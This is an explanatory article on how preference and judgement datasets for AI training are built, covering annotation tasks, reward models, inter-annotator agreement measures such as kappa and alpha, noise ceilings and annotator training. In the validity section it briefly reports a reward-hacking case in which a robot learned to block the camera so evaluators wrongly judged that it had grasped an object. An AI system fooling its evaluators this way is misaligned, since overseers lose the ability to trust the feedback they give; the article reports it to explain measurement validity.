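# Peer critique and annotator training in building preference and judgement datasets

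## What these datasets are and how people make them

Preference and judgement datasets are collections of human verdicts, mostly on text, that AI developers use to train and test models. An item is one unit of a dataset, such as a question, a pair of answers or an argument. A preference dataset records which of two or more AI answers people judged better. A judgement dataset holds items together with human scores of their quality or correctness. The people who compare, score or write items are called annotators, or raters when the task is scoring.

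Much of the work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, depends on preference and judgement data. Many items have no official answer to check annotators against, so project organisers try to make the data trustworthy by controlling how it is produced. They train annotators to apply a common standard and use peer critique, in which another annotator or an expert criticises an item or rating in writing and its author can respond.

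### Comparing, scoring and writing

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into labelling (such as drawing a box around each person in a photograph), evaluation and production. Alignment data comes mainly from evaluation and production, which here cover three kinds of work. Annotators evaluate answers by comparing them or by scoring them one at a time, and they produce data by writing questions.

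In a comparison, an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote rhymed couplets in which an ocean grows in the fish's heart, and the other wrote looser verse about a three-second memory and the hope of fresh flakes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators saw two answers side by side and chose on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and could add a note explaining their choice. Some projects use an even number of points to rule out ties. Developers often reduce the scale to a plain "A" or "B" before training.

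The way answers are presented can affect annotators' judgements. Under the written instructions in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), annotators don't see which model wrote which answer, and the order of A and B changes at random from row to row. The instructions also tell annotators to ignore stray formatting marks, such as the asterisks that would produce bold type. Comparisons are relative, so when both answers to a question are wrong, the record shows only which one the annotator found less bad.

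Scoring takes one item at a time and needs a rubric, the written rules that define each score or label. In a very simple one from Lambert, a 5 means the answer is correct, clear and notably helpful, and a 1 means it is incorrect or unhelpful. Rubrics for real projects tend to be more specific. One in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), for conversations between patients and an AI health assistant, gives the lowest score to replies that are consistently uninformative, so wordy that they bury the key facts, or so brief that they seem dismissive. It gives the same score to an assistant that openly judges the patient's choices, and a 4 to conversations too short to assess.

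A rubric can also be a checklist for a single request. Lambert reprints one for a user who asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some items are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are looser principles, such as engaging language. Rubrics can also be used for arguments. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues scored critiques of philosophical positions on strength, clarity and several other qualities. A project can also combine scoring with comparison. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first scored each answer alone on qualities such as factual grounding and safety, then compared the answers side by side.

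In the third kind of work, the annotator writes the item. Suppose a physics teacher writes this question: "A pendulum swings down from a height of 20 centimetres. How fast does it move at its lowest point?" The teacher also supplies the answer, about 2 metres per second, and a short derivation: potential energy turns into kinetic energy, so the speed is √(2 × 9.8 × 0.2). In a small example of peer critique, a colleague reads the question and may ask whether the height is measured from the floor or from the lowest point of the swing, whether the pendulum starts from rest, and whether the solver should ignore air resistance. The teacher had settled these points in advance and so did not notice that the question leaves them open. A revised version begins, "A pendulum bob starts from rest 20 centimetres above its lowest point", and adds that air resistance is negligible.

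A single reference answer is not enough to grade a task that allows several good answers. For *CL-bench* (2026), which tests how well AI models learn from material they are given, experts in each field wrote yes-or-no criteria for every task, 16.6 on average.

### What developers do with the data

Developers use many of the comparisons to train reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The reward model is used because people could not read and score every answer in such a run.

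The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 per cent. In training, the penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the answer the annotator chose. With A two points ahead, the penalty is about 0.13 if the annotator chose A. The formula treats a mistaken click the same as a considered judgement, so if the annotator meant A but clicked B, the penalty is about 2.13 and training moves the two scores closer together.

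Developers also use human verdicts to build and check AI judges, which are language models that compare or score answers in place of a person. AI judges are attractive largely because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more in 2026, and that of an AI preference at less than a cent. Developers can train a judge on human scores, or test an existing model on items that people have already labelled. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides such a test, with 2,458 cases in which human annotators decided whether an AI's work met a given criterion.

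The third use is to evaluate a model directly. The annotators in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* compared versions of a model from before and after training, so their choices measured whether the training had helped. In *CL-bench*, the human work goes into the criteria. A language model then checks each solution against them, and a solution succeeds only if it meets every one.

### Why there is often no answer key

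Some questions, such as "Who is the president of the United States?", have a right answer at any given time. A program can check the result of a sum, so developers can train models on such tasks without asking anyone's opinion. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, the vast majority of real-world tasks can't be checked this way.

The reasons differ by task. The verdict on the goldfish poems is partly a matter of taste. People disagree about the answer to an ethics question and have no accepted method for settling it, though they can still judge whether a particular argument is good. The pendulum question has a right answer, but its writer supplies the answer key, and someone has to check whether the key is right.

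Projects fill part of the gap with gold items, which have trusted labels and are used to teach or test annotators. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) describes how managers prepare the answers in advance, so that trainees quickly learn where they went wrong. This works best for tasks with strict rules and takes a lot of preparation. Gold items can also be used for tasks that involve taste, if the project is willing to treat some people's taste as the standard. For *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, 20 professional artists labelled 600 pairs, and would-be annotators had to match the reference labels on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set.

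Gold items, which have trusted answers, cover only a small share of a dataset. As Harvey and colleagues point out, nobody would need annotators if every item had a trusted answer. If gold items differ from the rest of the data, they will also miss the mistakes annotators make there. Confidence in most labels therefore has to come from confidence in the process that produced them, and *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) cautions that no way of managing that process guarantees good data.

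### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether repeated labelling gives the same result. Validity is whether the result measures what the project intended to measure.

Researchers can test reliability by having several annotators judge the same item independently. Inter-annotator agreement is how often, or how closely, their judgements match. Researchers usually correct it for matches expected by chance, using coefficients such as Cohen's kappa. They can also ask the same person to judge an item twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

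Validity is harder to test, and agreement does not establish it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early system that learned tasks from people who watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it had grasped it. If five people had judged each clip, all five would have seen the same flat image and would probably have agreed on the wrong label. More evaluators, or more careful ones, would not have helped. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which let people judge depth.

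Text annotators can also agree and be wrong, since they can all misread a concept or misinterpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Reliability still matters because it limits how valid the data can be. If two raters apply the same rubric to the same answer and give it a 1 and a 5, at least one score does not measure what the rubric describes.

### The steps from recruitment to audit

Three groups do most of the work of building these datasets. Crowd workers do short paid tasks through online platforms, usually without special training in the subject. Specialists, such as doctors, lawyers or physicists, are contracted for their knowledge, often through a company that sells data to AI developers. Researchers design the project and write the rubric, and in small projects they may also do the rating. People from different groups can judge the same item. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for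 Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for example, describes a preference dataset in which two crowd workers and two domain experts judged each pair of answers.

A project that uses every safeguard goes through eight steps.

| Step | What happens | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Candidates show their qualifications or take a test, often on gold items | Researchers or a data company choose |
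| Instruct | Annotators study the rubric and practise on examples | Researchers write the material and teach |
| Calibrate | Several annotators score the same items independently, then compare and discuss the results before going on | Annotators, with a researcher in charge |
| Produce | Annotators compare, score or write the items | Crowd workers for everyday judgements, specialists for expert ones |
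| Criticise | A second person criticises an item or a rating in writing | Fellow annotators or another specialist |
| Revise | The author answers the criticism and changes, defends or withdraws the work | The original annotator |
| Adjudicate | Discussion or a further expert's decision settles the remaining disagreements | The annotators, a senior specialist or a researcher |
| Audit | Someone checks a sample of the finished dataset afresh | Researchers or specialists who did not produce it |

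Many projects leave some of these out. A preference between two poems gives peers little to criticise, so comparison projects tend to rely on selection, instructions and several votes per pair. Peer criticism is much more necessary for written questions. Adjudication can be done on a small scale. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a test built on gaps in research plans, two graduate-level annotators independently labelled each item in a manually reviewed subset, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements.

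The steps also repeat. According to Lambert, commercial preference data typically arrives in weekly batches, and a small contract may run for six weeks. The buyer and seller spend the first weeks on calibration, and the buyer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones.

Which step to go back to depends on what went wrong. Harvey and colleagues separate five sources of trouble. An annotator who did not follow the instructions may need retraining, but if the instructions do not determine an answer, retraining won't help and someone has to rewrite them. Sometimes the item lacks the necessary information, as when a photograph is too blurred to identify, and the project has to repair or drop it. Sometimes the label depends on the annotator's values, and the instructions may or may not be able to settle it. The last source is the identity of the annotator. If a crowd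 worker passes a preference task to a chatbot, the answers may look sensible, but they are not a record of people's preferences.

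## How agreement between annotators is measured

When two annotators label the same items independently, a table can show how often each combination of labels occurred. Agreement measures summarise that table in one number. They differ in how they treat near misses and how much agreement they attribute to chance, so agreement on the same labels can look excellent on one measure and mediocre on another.

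All of these measures assume that the annotators worked alone. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of the measures, cites three conditions from the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff. The project should finalize its written instructions before the test, state how it chose the annotators, and keep them from consulting one another. Once people have discussed an item, their agreement no longer shows whether the instructions alone would have led them to the same label. Similarly, long-standing colleagues may agree because they know what the research is for.

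### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement, or observed agreement (P_o), is the number of items on which two annotators chose the same label, divided by the total number of items. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across projects. Two people who pick at random between two labels will match half the time, and with three labels, a third of the time. Chance agreement is also higher when one label is much more common than the others. If two annotators each give one label to a random 95 per cent of items and a second label to the rest, they will match on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 per cent, of items, so an observed agreement of 90 per cent would be slightly worse than chance.

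Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e, the agreement expected by chance, is found by multiplying the share of items to which the first annotator gave a label by the share to which the second gave it, then adding up the results for all labels. Kappa is the agreement the annotators achieved beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative below that. It applies when two annotators have labelled the same items with labels that have no order.

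Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of answers. Answer A always comes from a new version of a chatbot, and answer B from the old one. The table shows two possible batches.

| Batch | Both A | Both B | First A, second B | First B, second A | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 80 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 85% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Balanced | 43 | 42 | 8 | 7 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |

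In the skewed batch, the first annotator chose A 88 times and the second chose it 87 times. Chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.7812, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. In the balanced batch, the first annotator chose A 51 times and the second chose it 50 times. Chance agreement is 0.51 × 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

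The gap comes from the rarer label. In the skewed batch, the first annotator preferred the old version 12 times, and the second agreed on only 5 of those pairs. In the balanced batch, the first preferred it 49 times, and the second agreed on 42. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of agreement on that label. They consider the low value justified. Two people who always clicked A without reading would also agree, so annotators show that they can tell the answers apart by agreeing on the exceptions.

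Kappa also depends on what the labels stand for. If the software had shuffled the answers in the skewed batch of 100 judgements, so that A was just the answer on the left, the annotators would still have preferred the same answer in 85 pairs. But left and right would each have won about half the time, so chance agreement would have dropped to about 50 per cent and kappa would have risen to about 0.70. The lower kappa measures how well annotators agree on where the old version was better, and the higher one measures how consistently they pick the same answer. A kappa for preference data is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it measures.

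### Ordered scores, larger groups and missing labels

Ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa, for ordered scores, gives partial credit for near misses:

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

Each pair of scores has a penalty, which is zero when the scores match and otherwise is usually the distance between them (linear weights) or the square of that distance (quadratic weights). D_o is the average penalty for the scores the two raters actually gave, and D_e is the average penalty expected if each rater's scores were shuffled randomly across the items.

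Suppose two raters score 100 answers on a three-point rubric. Each gives 33 ones, 34 twos and 33 threes, and they agree on 80 answers, so ordinary kappa is 0.70. With quadratic weights, the disagreement expected by chance, D_e, is 1.32. If all 20 disagreements are one point apart, the observed disagreement, D_o, is 0.20 and weighted kappa is 0.85. If all 20 pair a 1 with a 3, D_o is 0.80 and weighted kappa is 0.39.

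*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used weighted kappa to measure how closely raters agreed with one another and, on five repeated questions, with their own earlier scores. Raters agreed most about whether answers were complete and least about whether they stayed within scope, a difference that an average across the whole rubric would have hidden.

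Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more annotators by counting the pairs who agree on each item. If two of three annotators choose A and the third chooses B, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item's agreement is 0.33. The average over all items is the observed agreement, P_o. To get the agreement expected by chance, P_e, researchers pool all the labels, square each option's share and add up the squares. Every item must have the same number of labels.

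Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works with any number of annotators, with items that some of them skipped, and with whatever penalty suits the labels:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

The formula has the same form as the one for weighted kappa, but D_e is the average penalty between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool, whoever gave them. For unordered labels the penalty is 1 for any mismatch, and for numerical scores it is usually the squared difference. The skewed batch has 200 labels, 175 As and 25 Bs. Two labels drawn from that pool differ with probability 2 × 175 × 25 / (200 × 199), or about 0.22. The annotators differed on 15% of the pairs, so alpha is about 0.32.

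Pooling makes a difference when one annotator favours a label. Suppose that in all 15 split pairs the first annotator had chosen A and the second B. Their disagreement would be entirely systematic, yet Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.31 to 0.35, because chance agreement is lower when annotators use the labels at different rates, while alpha would stay at 0.32. Artstein and Poesio therefore recommend measuring reliability with alpha or another coefficient that pools the labels. They add that the difference is usually small and shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

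For numerical scores, researchers often report the correlation between raters. If x_i and y_i are the two raters' scores for item i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

Correlation measures how closely two raters' scores rise and fall together, and ignores any constant gap between them. If one rater gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the raters never give the same score. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71 because it takes the gap into account. The gap is harmless if the scores are only used to rank the answers, but it matters if a project keeps every answer that scores at least 4.

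*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, also describes the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items and how much from raters and random error. Some versions apply to a single rater's scores and others to the average of several raters' scores, so a figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they used.

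| Measure | When it applies | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any labels, as a first look | High whenever one label dominates |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators, unordered labels | Hard to keep high when one label is rare |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered scores | Depends on the chosen penalties |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more annotators, unordered labels | Needs equal numbers of labels per item |
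| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, gaps in the data, any type of label | Depends on the chosen penalties |
| Pearson's correlation | Two raters, numerical scores | Ignores a constant gap between raters |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, from single raters or averaged | Has several versions with different values |

### One set of ratings, seven figures

Ten experts reviewed 45 questions from *MTBBench* (2025), a test of AI models on cancer cases. They marked each question as good, in need of minor rewording, or inappropriate. The paper reports seven measures of their agreement.

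| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean agreement between pairs of experts | 0.94 |
| Overall agreement | 0.91 |
| PABAK | 0.91 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 |
| Mean Cohen's kappa | 0.81 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.79 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.79 |

The values fall into two groups because the measures make different assumptions about chance. A kappa near 0.8 and a pairwise agreement of 0.94 imply a chance agreement of roughly 0.7, so one label, presumably "good", made up about four-fifths of the ratings. The kappas and alpha subtract that chance agreement, while PABAK and AC1 subtract much less.

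PABAK stands for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. For k labels it is

PABAK = (k × P_o − 1) / (k − 1)

which amounts to assuming that all k labels are equally likely by chance. With three labels and 0.94 agreement it gives 0.91, as in the table. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic advice that language models give in India, uses PABAK for a check on translations into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The validators accepted nearly all the translations, and the paper leaves out Cohen's kappa as uninformative in such a case.

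A project can raise PABAK just by adding labels that nobody uses, a weakness Artstein and Poesio point out in discussing the same formula under an older name, S. In the skewed batch PABAK is 0.70. If the annotators had been offered three more labels and never used them, it would be 0.81 for the same judgements.

AC1, proposed by the statistician Kilem Gwet, estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. With two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of items given one of the labels, averaged over the annotators. It shrinks as the labels become more lopsided, while kappa's estimate grows. In the skewed batch it is 0.22 instead of kappa's 0.78, which gives an AC1 of 0.81.

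Kappa can be zero when annotators agree on almost every item. This happened in parts of the data for *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms in social media posts, where one annotator had given every item the same label. If one annotator marks all 100 items "correct" and another marks 95 of them "correct", observed and chance agreement are both 0.95, so kappa is exactly 0. The second annotator may have caught five real errors or made five mistakes, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

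A high percentage of agreement can also be misleading. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compares three language models that annotated medical answers. On whether an answer dealt with resource use, the models agreed most of the time because they nearly always said no. Their kappas were low because they did not agree on which answers deserved a yes. For safety ratings, where one label often dominates, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement, pairwise kappa and alpha together. With two annotators and two labels, researchers can simply print the four counts, and readers can calculate any of the coefficients from them.

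### What counts as good agreement

The best-known scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. In 1980 Krippendorff set a stricter standard, treating values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as fit only for tentative conclusions. His thresholds spread to language research after Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged the field to adopt kappa.

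The 0.8 threshold for reliability was later used more broadly than it was first intended. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces it to Krippendorff's remark that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. He was not discussing data for training models, and he later described 0.8 as a low standard even for content analysis.

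Whether agreement meets a fixed threshold also depends on the coefficient. Agreement among the experts in *MTBBench* is just below 0.8 on alpha but well above it on AC1. The two batches of answer pairs have the same percent agreement, but only the balanced batch has a kappa above 0.67.

Small samples add uncertainty. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for kappa of about 0.05 to 0.58 in the skewed batch, which ranges from almost no agreement beyond chance to nearly the top of Landis and Koch's "moderate" band. The interval for the balanced batch is narrower, from about 0.56 to 0.84. James recommends reporting such intervals. Doing so would settle many arguments about whether 0.78 is good enough, because it would show that the data can't distinguish 0.78 from 0.70 or 0.85.

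The acceptable level of agreement also depends on the task. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, a paper on data for educational AI, give the example of a method for observing students' engagement in class, in which trainees can start collecting data once they reach a kappa of 0.6 with a certified trainer. Judging whether a pupil is confused takes more interpretation than judging whether a tutor said the pupil's name, so the same threshold would be too strict for the first label and too lenient for the second. Even a dataset with a low kappa may contain a useful subset, such as the clear cases on which raters with different backgrounds agree.

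A team that has to meet a threshold can also be tempted to discuss disagreements until the agreement score is high enough. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes an experiment in which two experts checked whether texts were factually consistent. Fleiss' kappa was 0.486 for their independent labels and 0.851 after they had discussed their disagreements. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but only the first figure estimates how closely two other experts, working alone, would agree.

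A low agreement score is most useful as a reason to look at the disagreements, which may all involve one label, one part of the rubric or one annotator.

### The ceiling that noisy labels set

Disagreement between raters limits how well a model can do when developers test it against human scores. Even a model that judged every answer perfectly would appear to make mistakes wherever the human score was wrong.

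Classical test theory, a framework from psychology, gives a way to calculate the limit. It models a rater's score as X = T + e, where T, the true score, is the average that an answer would get from a very large group of raters, and e is the individual rater's error. Suppose two raters' scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.64, and the raters have independent errors with equal variance. Independent errors don't contribute to the correlation, so it comes entirely from T. The variance of T is therefore 0.64, and that of the error is 0.36.

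A perfect model would predict T. Its correlation with one rater would be the covariance, 0.64, divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

0.64 / (√0.64 × √1) = √0.64 = 0.80

The average of the two raters is a better target, because averaging halves the error variance to 0.18. The variance of the average is 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82, and the perfect model's correlation with it is

0.64 / (√0.64 × √0.82) ≈ 0.88

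When n raters' scores correlate with each other at ρ, the highest correlation a model's scores can be expected to reach with the raters' average is the square root of nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.6, using ten raters instead of one would raise this ceiling from about 0.77 to about 0.97.

The correlation of 0.64 between the raters is not an upper limit for a model, because noise in both raters' scores lowers it and a perfect model would add none. A third rater, as noisy as the first two, would correlate with their average at about 0.71. A model that correlated with that average at 0.75 would do better than a typical rater but still be far from perfect.

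Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, applied this reasoning to automated essay scoring, where researchers usually measure success with quadratic weighted kappa. Many had used the kappa between two human raters as the ceiling. Uto derived two better ceilings from the same data. The theoretical ceiling is the kappa a perfect model could reach against the average of two raters' scores, and the human-like ceiling is the kappa a model as noisy as a single rater could reach. In simulations with known true scores, the estimated theoretical ceiling was within about 0.01 of the perfect model's actual kappa at every noise level.

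Uto then tried the method on two collections of real essays. ASAP contains essays on eight set topics, and ELLIPSE contains essays by learners of English. The table gives averages, along with the results of a scoring model built on BERT, an older language model.

| Collection | Between two humans | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling | BERT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.752 |
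| ELLIPSE | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.538 |

On ELLIPSE, the BERT model scores above the human–human agreement figure but below what one more human rater would achieve. A stronger published system reached 0.685 on a somewhat different split of the essays. The theoretical ceiling is well above that score, although the human–human figure would suggest that the system had no room left to improve. Similar estimates are possible wherever several people score each item, and one exists for the rated philosophical arguments of Cooper and colleagues.

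The calculation depends on the raters' errors being independent. Uto warns that if raters share a bias, the real ceiling for an ideal model may be lower. Suppose that, of the 0.64 the raters share, only 0.49 reflects the quality of the answers and 0.15 comes from a liking for confident prose that is unrelated to quality. The raters still correlate at 0.64, and the formulas still give ceilings of 0.80 and 0.88. But a model that measured quality perfectly would correlate at only 0.70 with one rater and 0.77 with the average. A model that had also learned the liking for confident prose would reach 0.80 and 0.88, so the test would rank the biased model first.

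### Why agreement does not establish validity

Better agreement statistics can't detect a bias that all the raters share, or a rubric that rewards surface features. Thomas and Borchers's 2026 paper gives the example of measuring "student engagement" by counting raised hands. Observers can agree almost perfectly on the count, but a model trained on their labels will miss every pupil who is quietly absorbed. A rubric for AI answers that rewarded the number of sources cited would have the same flaw, because raters would rarely disagree about the number even when the sources did not support the answer.

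Agreement also depends on how easy the items are. In the ceiling example, the raters' error variance was 0.36 and the variance of the true scores was 0.64. If adding some obviously terrible and obviously excellent answers raises the variance of the true scores to 1.44, the correlation between the raters rises to 1.44 / 1.80 = 0.80, even though they are no better at judging the answers in the middle. A dataset meant to separate two good models needs an agreement figure for pairs of similar quality, because a figure for the whole dataset may hide low agreement on those pairs.

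Reidsma and Carletta tested how different kinds of disagreement affect a trained model. They generated 3,000 items, each with one of five roughly equally common correct labels, and corrupted the labels to imitate human error. They trained a neural network on 2,000 items with corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels, as a real project would, and once against the correct ones. They repeated this with kappas from 0 to 1 and with features that predicted the labels weakly or strongly.

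When the simulated annotators' errors were random, the network performed well even at low kappas because the errors contained no pattern for it to learn. Its real accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy, since it was sometimes right where the test label was wrong. When the annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and the test counted some of those mistakes as correct. This inflated measured accuracy once kappa fell below about 0.55 if the features predicted the labels very strongly. With a strong or moderate relationship between features and labels, the inflation appeared at kappas that researchers commonly accept, and with a weak one it could appear even above 0.8.

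Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreements contain a pattern that a model could learn. Finding no link is weaker evidence, because the sample may be too small or both annotators may make the same mistake. Their results come from a simulation with one simple kind of bias, so the exact thresholds should not be applied to preference data. However, a model trained on answers that annotators overrated for their length could be misled in the same way.

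Artstein and Poesio accept that agreement is a poor guide to how well a model will learn from data, but they defend measuring it as a minimum test of whether the instructions describe something people can recognise. That seems right, and agreement and accuracy sometimes improve together. *Beyond Agreement* describes work in which raters compared pupils' short answers in pairs instead of placing each in a category. Their alpha was 0.80 rather than 0.66, and their accuracy rose by 13 per cent.

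*Beyond Agreement* argues that educational AI relies too heavily on agreement and should check labels against something outside the raters' judgements. In one example, tutors taking a course wrote what they would say to a struggling pupil and answered multiple-choice questions on the same skill. Human scores for the written answers correlated with the multiple-choice results at 0.42, and scores from a language model, LearnLM, correlated at 0.48. The figures are too close to show that the model was the better judge, but the comparison does not depend on the human scores being correct.

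Such checks need an outcome that someone can measure separately, and judgements of poems and philosophical arguments have no such outcome. Projects can compare these labels with experts' judgements, but experts trained in the same tradition may also share a bias.

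## Selecting and instructing annotators before the work starts

Before annotation starts, a project can raise agreement by selecting people who already judge as the researchers do, or by teaching people to judge that way. Most projects do both, so researchers can rarely tell from a high agreement figure which one produced it. The difference matters when a project needs more annotators. If the agreement came from teaching, the researchers can train more people, but if it came from selection, they will have to test many more candidates.

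### Recruitment and the screening test

For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, the researchers used the online platform Prolific to find native English speakers in the US, the UK and Canada. Candidates needed a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99 per cent on earlier jobs. Such requirements are easy to apply but only loosely related to the work. A high approval rating shows that earlier clients accepted someone's answers, but those clients may have checked very little.

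In a screening test, candidates perform the task itself by judging items with known answers, and the researchers keep those who reach a pass mark. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, lists agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as the two usual standards. The test for *HPSv3*, an image preference dataset, used agreement with professional artists.

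*HREF* screened 50 candidates with ten pairs of answers that were easy to tell apart, set the pass mark at nine, and recruited 16 people. Someone clicking at random would pass about 1 per cent of the time, and someone who gets 95 per cent of easy pairs right would pass about 91 per cent of the time. The test is therefore good at removing people who don't read, but it can't show how candidates handle close calls, which make up much of the real work. On the real data, agreement among those who passed averaged 67 per cent and ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 per cent across 11 kinds of task.

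Harder test items would separate candidates better, but someone has to decide the correct choice for each. When an item compares two decent answers of similar quality, the test partly measures whether a candidate shares the researchers' taste.

### Written guidelines and worked examples

Guidelines put what the researchers have learned from doing the task into a form that new annotators can follow. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe an OpenAI project that trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few annotators and discussed disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. Questions from the early annotators went into a list of common questions and answers.

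The instructions for comparing summaries included a worked example and listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style. For scoring, the researchers described what a 1, a 4 and a 7 looked like and supplied example summaries with their own scores and explanations. One rule capped the accuracy score at 5 out of 7 if a summary contained anything, however small, that was not in the post. Without this rule, raters might have disagreed about whether to penalise harmless additions.

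The instructions stated that no rule settled how much clarity an annotator should give up for accuracy, and that annotators would learn this through practice and feedback. Guidelines often fail in this way because they define each quality but not how to trade one off against another. Even a clear written standard may not be enough. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search dog handlers, gave raters written benchmarks for each score, but at least some of them needed more. The paper suggests letting such raters discuss the score levels and see examples of how they differ.

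### Practice with feedback

In the summarisation project, new annotators were paid to practise on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the annotators who met minimum requirements for speed and for agreement with the researchers' choices.

Psychologists have studied similar methods since the 1970s, mainly to help managers rate employees. Their most successful method is frame-of-reference training, in which raters learn a common standard from scored examples. The trainer defines each quality and describes behaviour that deserves a high, middling or low score. Trainees watch a video of someone at work, score the person's performance on their own and compare their scores. The trainer then gives and explains the target score, which experts set in advance. One standard version lasts about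 45 minutes.

The same procedure would work for AI answers. Suppose most trainees give a correct but rambling answer 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. The trainer reveals that the target score is 3 and explains that the reader has to get through four paragraphs to find the answer. The trainees can then compare the next rambling answer with this one.

Rater error training only warns people about common mistakes, such as leniency (scoring too generously) and the halo effect (letting an overall impression influence the scores for separate qualities). But a pattern that looks like an error may be correct. An answer that is both accurate and clear deserves a 5 for each quality, yet a rater who has learned to distrust matching scores may lower one of them to 3.

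Training raters to eliminate the signs of error, such as halo, is a poor way to get accurate ratings. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, found that training reduced halo but did not make ratings more accurate. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate people on video. Accuracy training made their ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy, and people who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of rater error and measures of accuracy, which helps explain these results.

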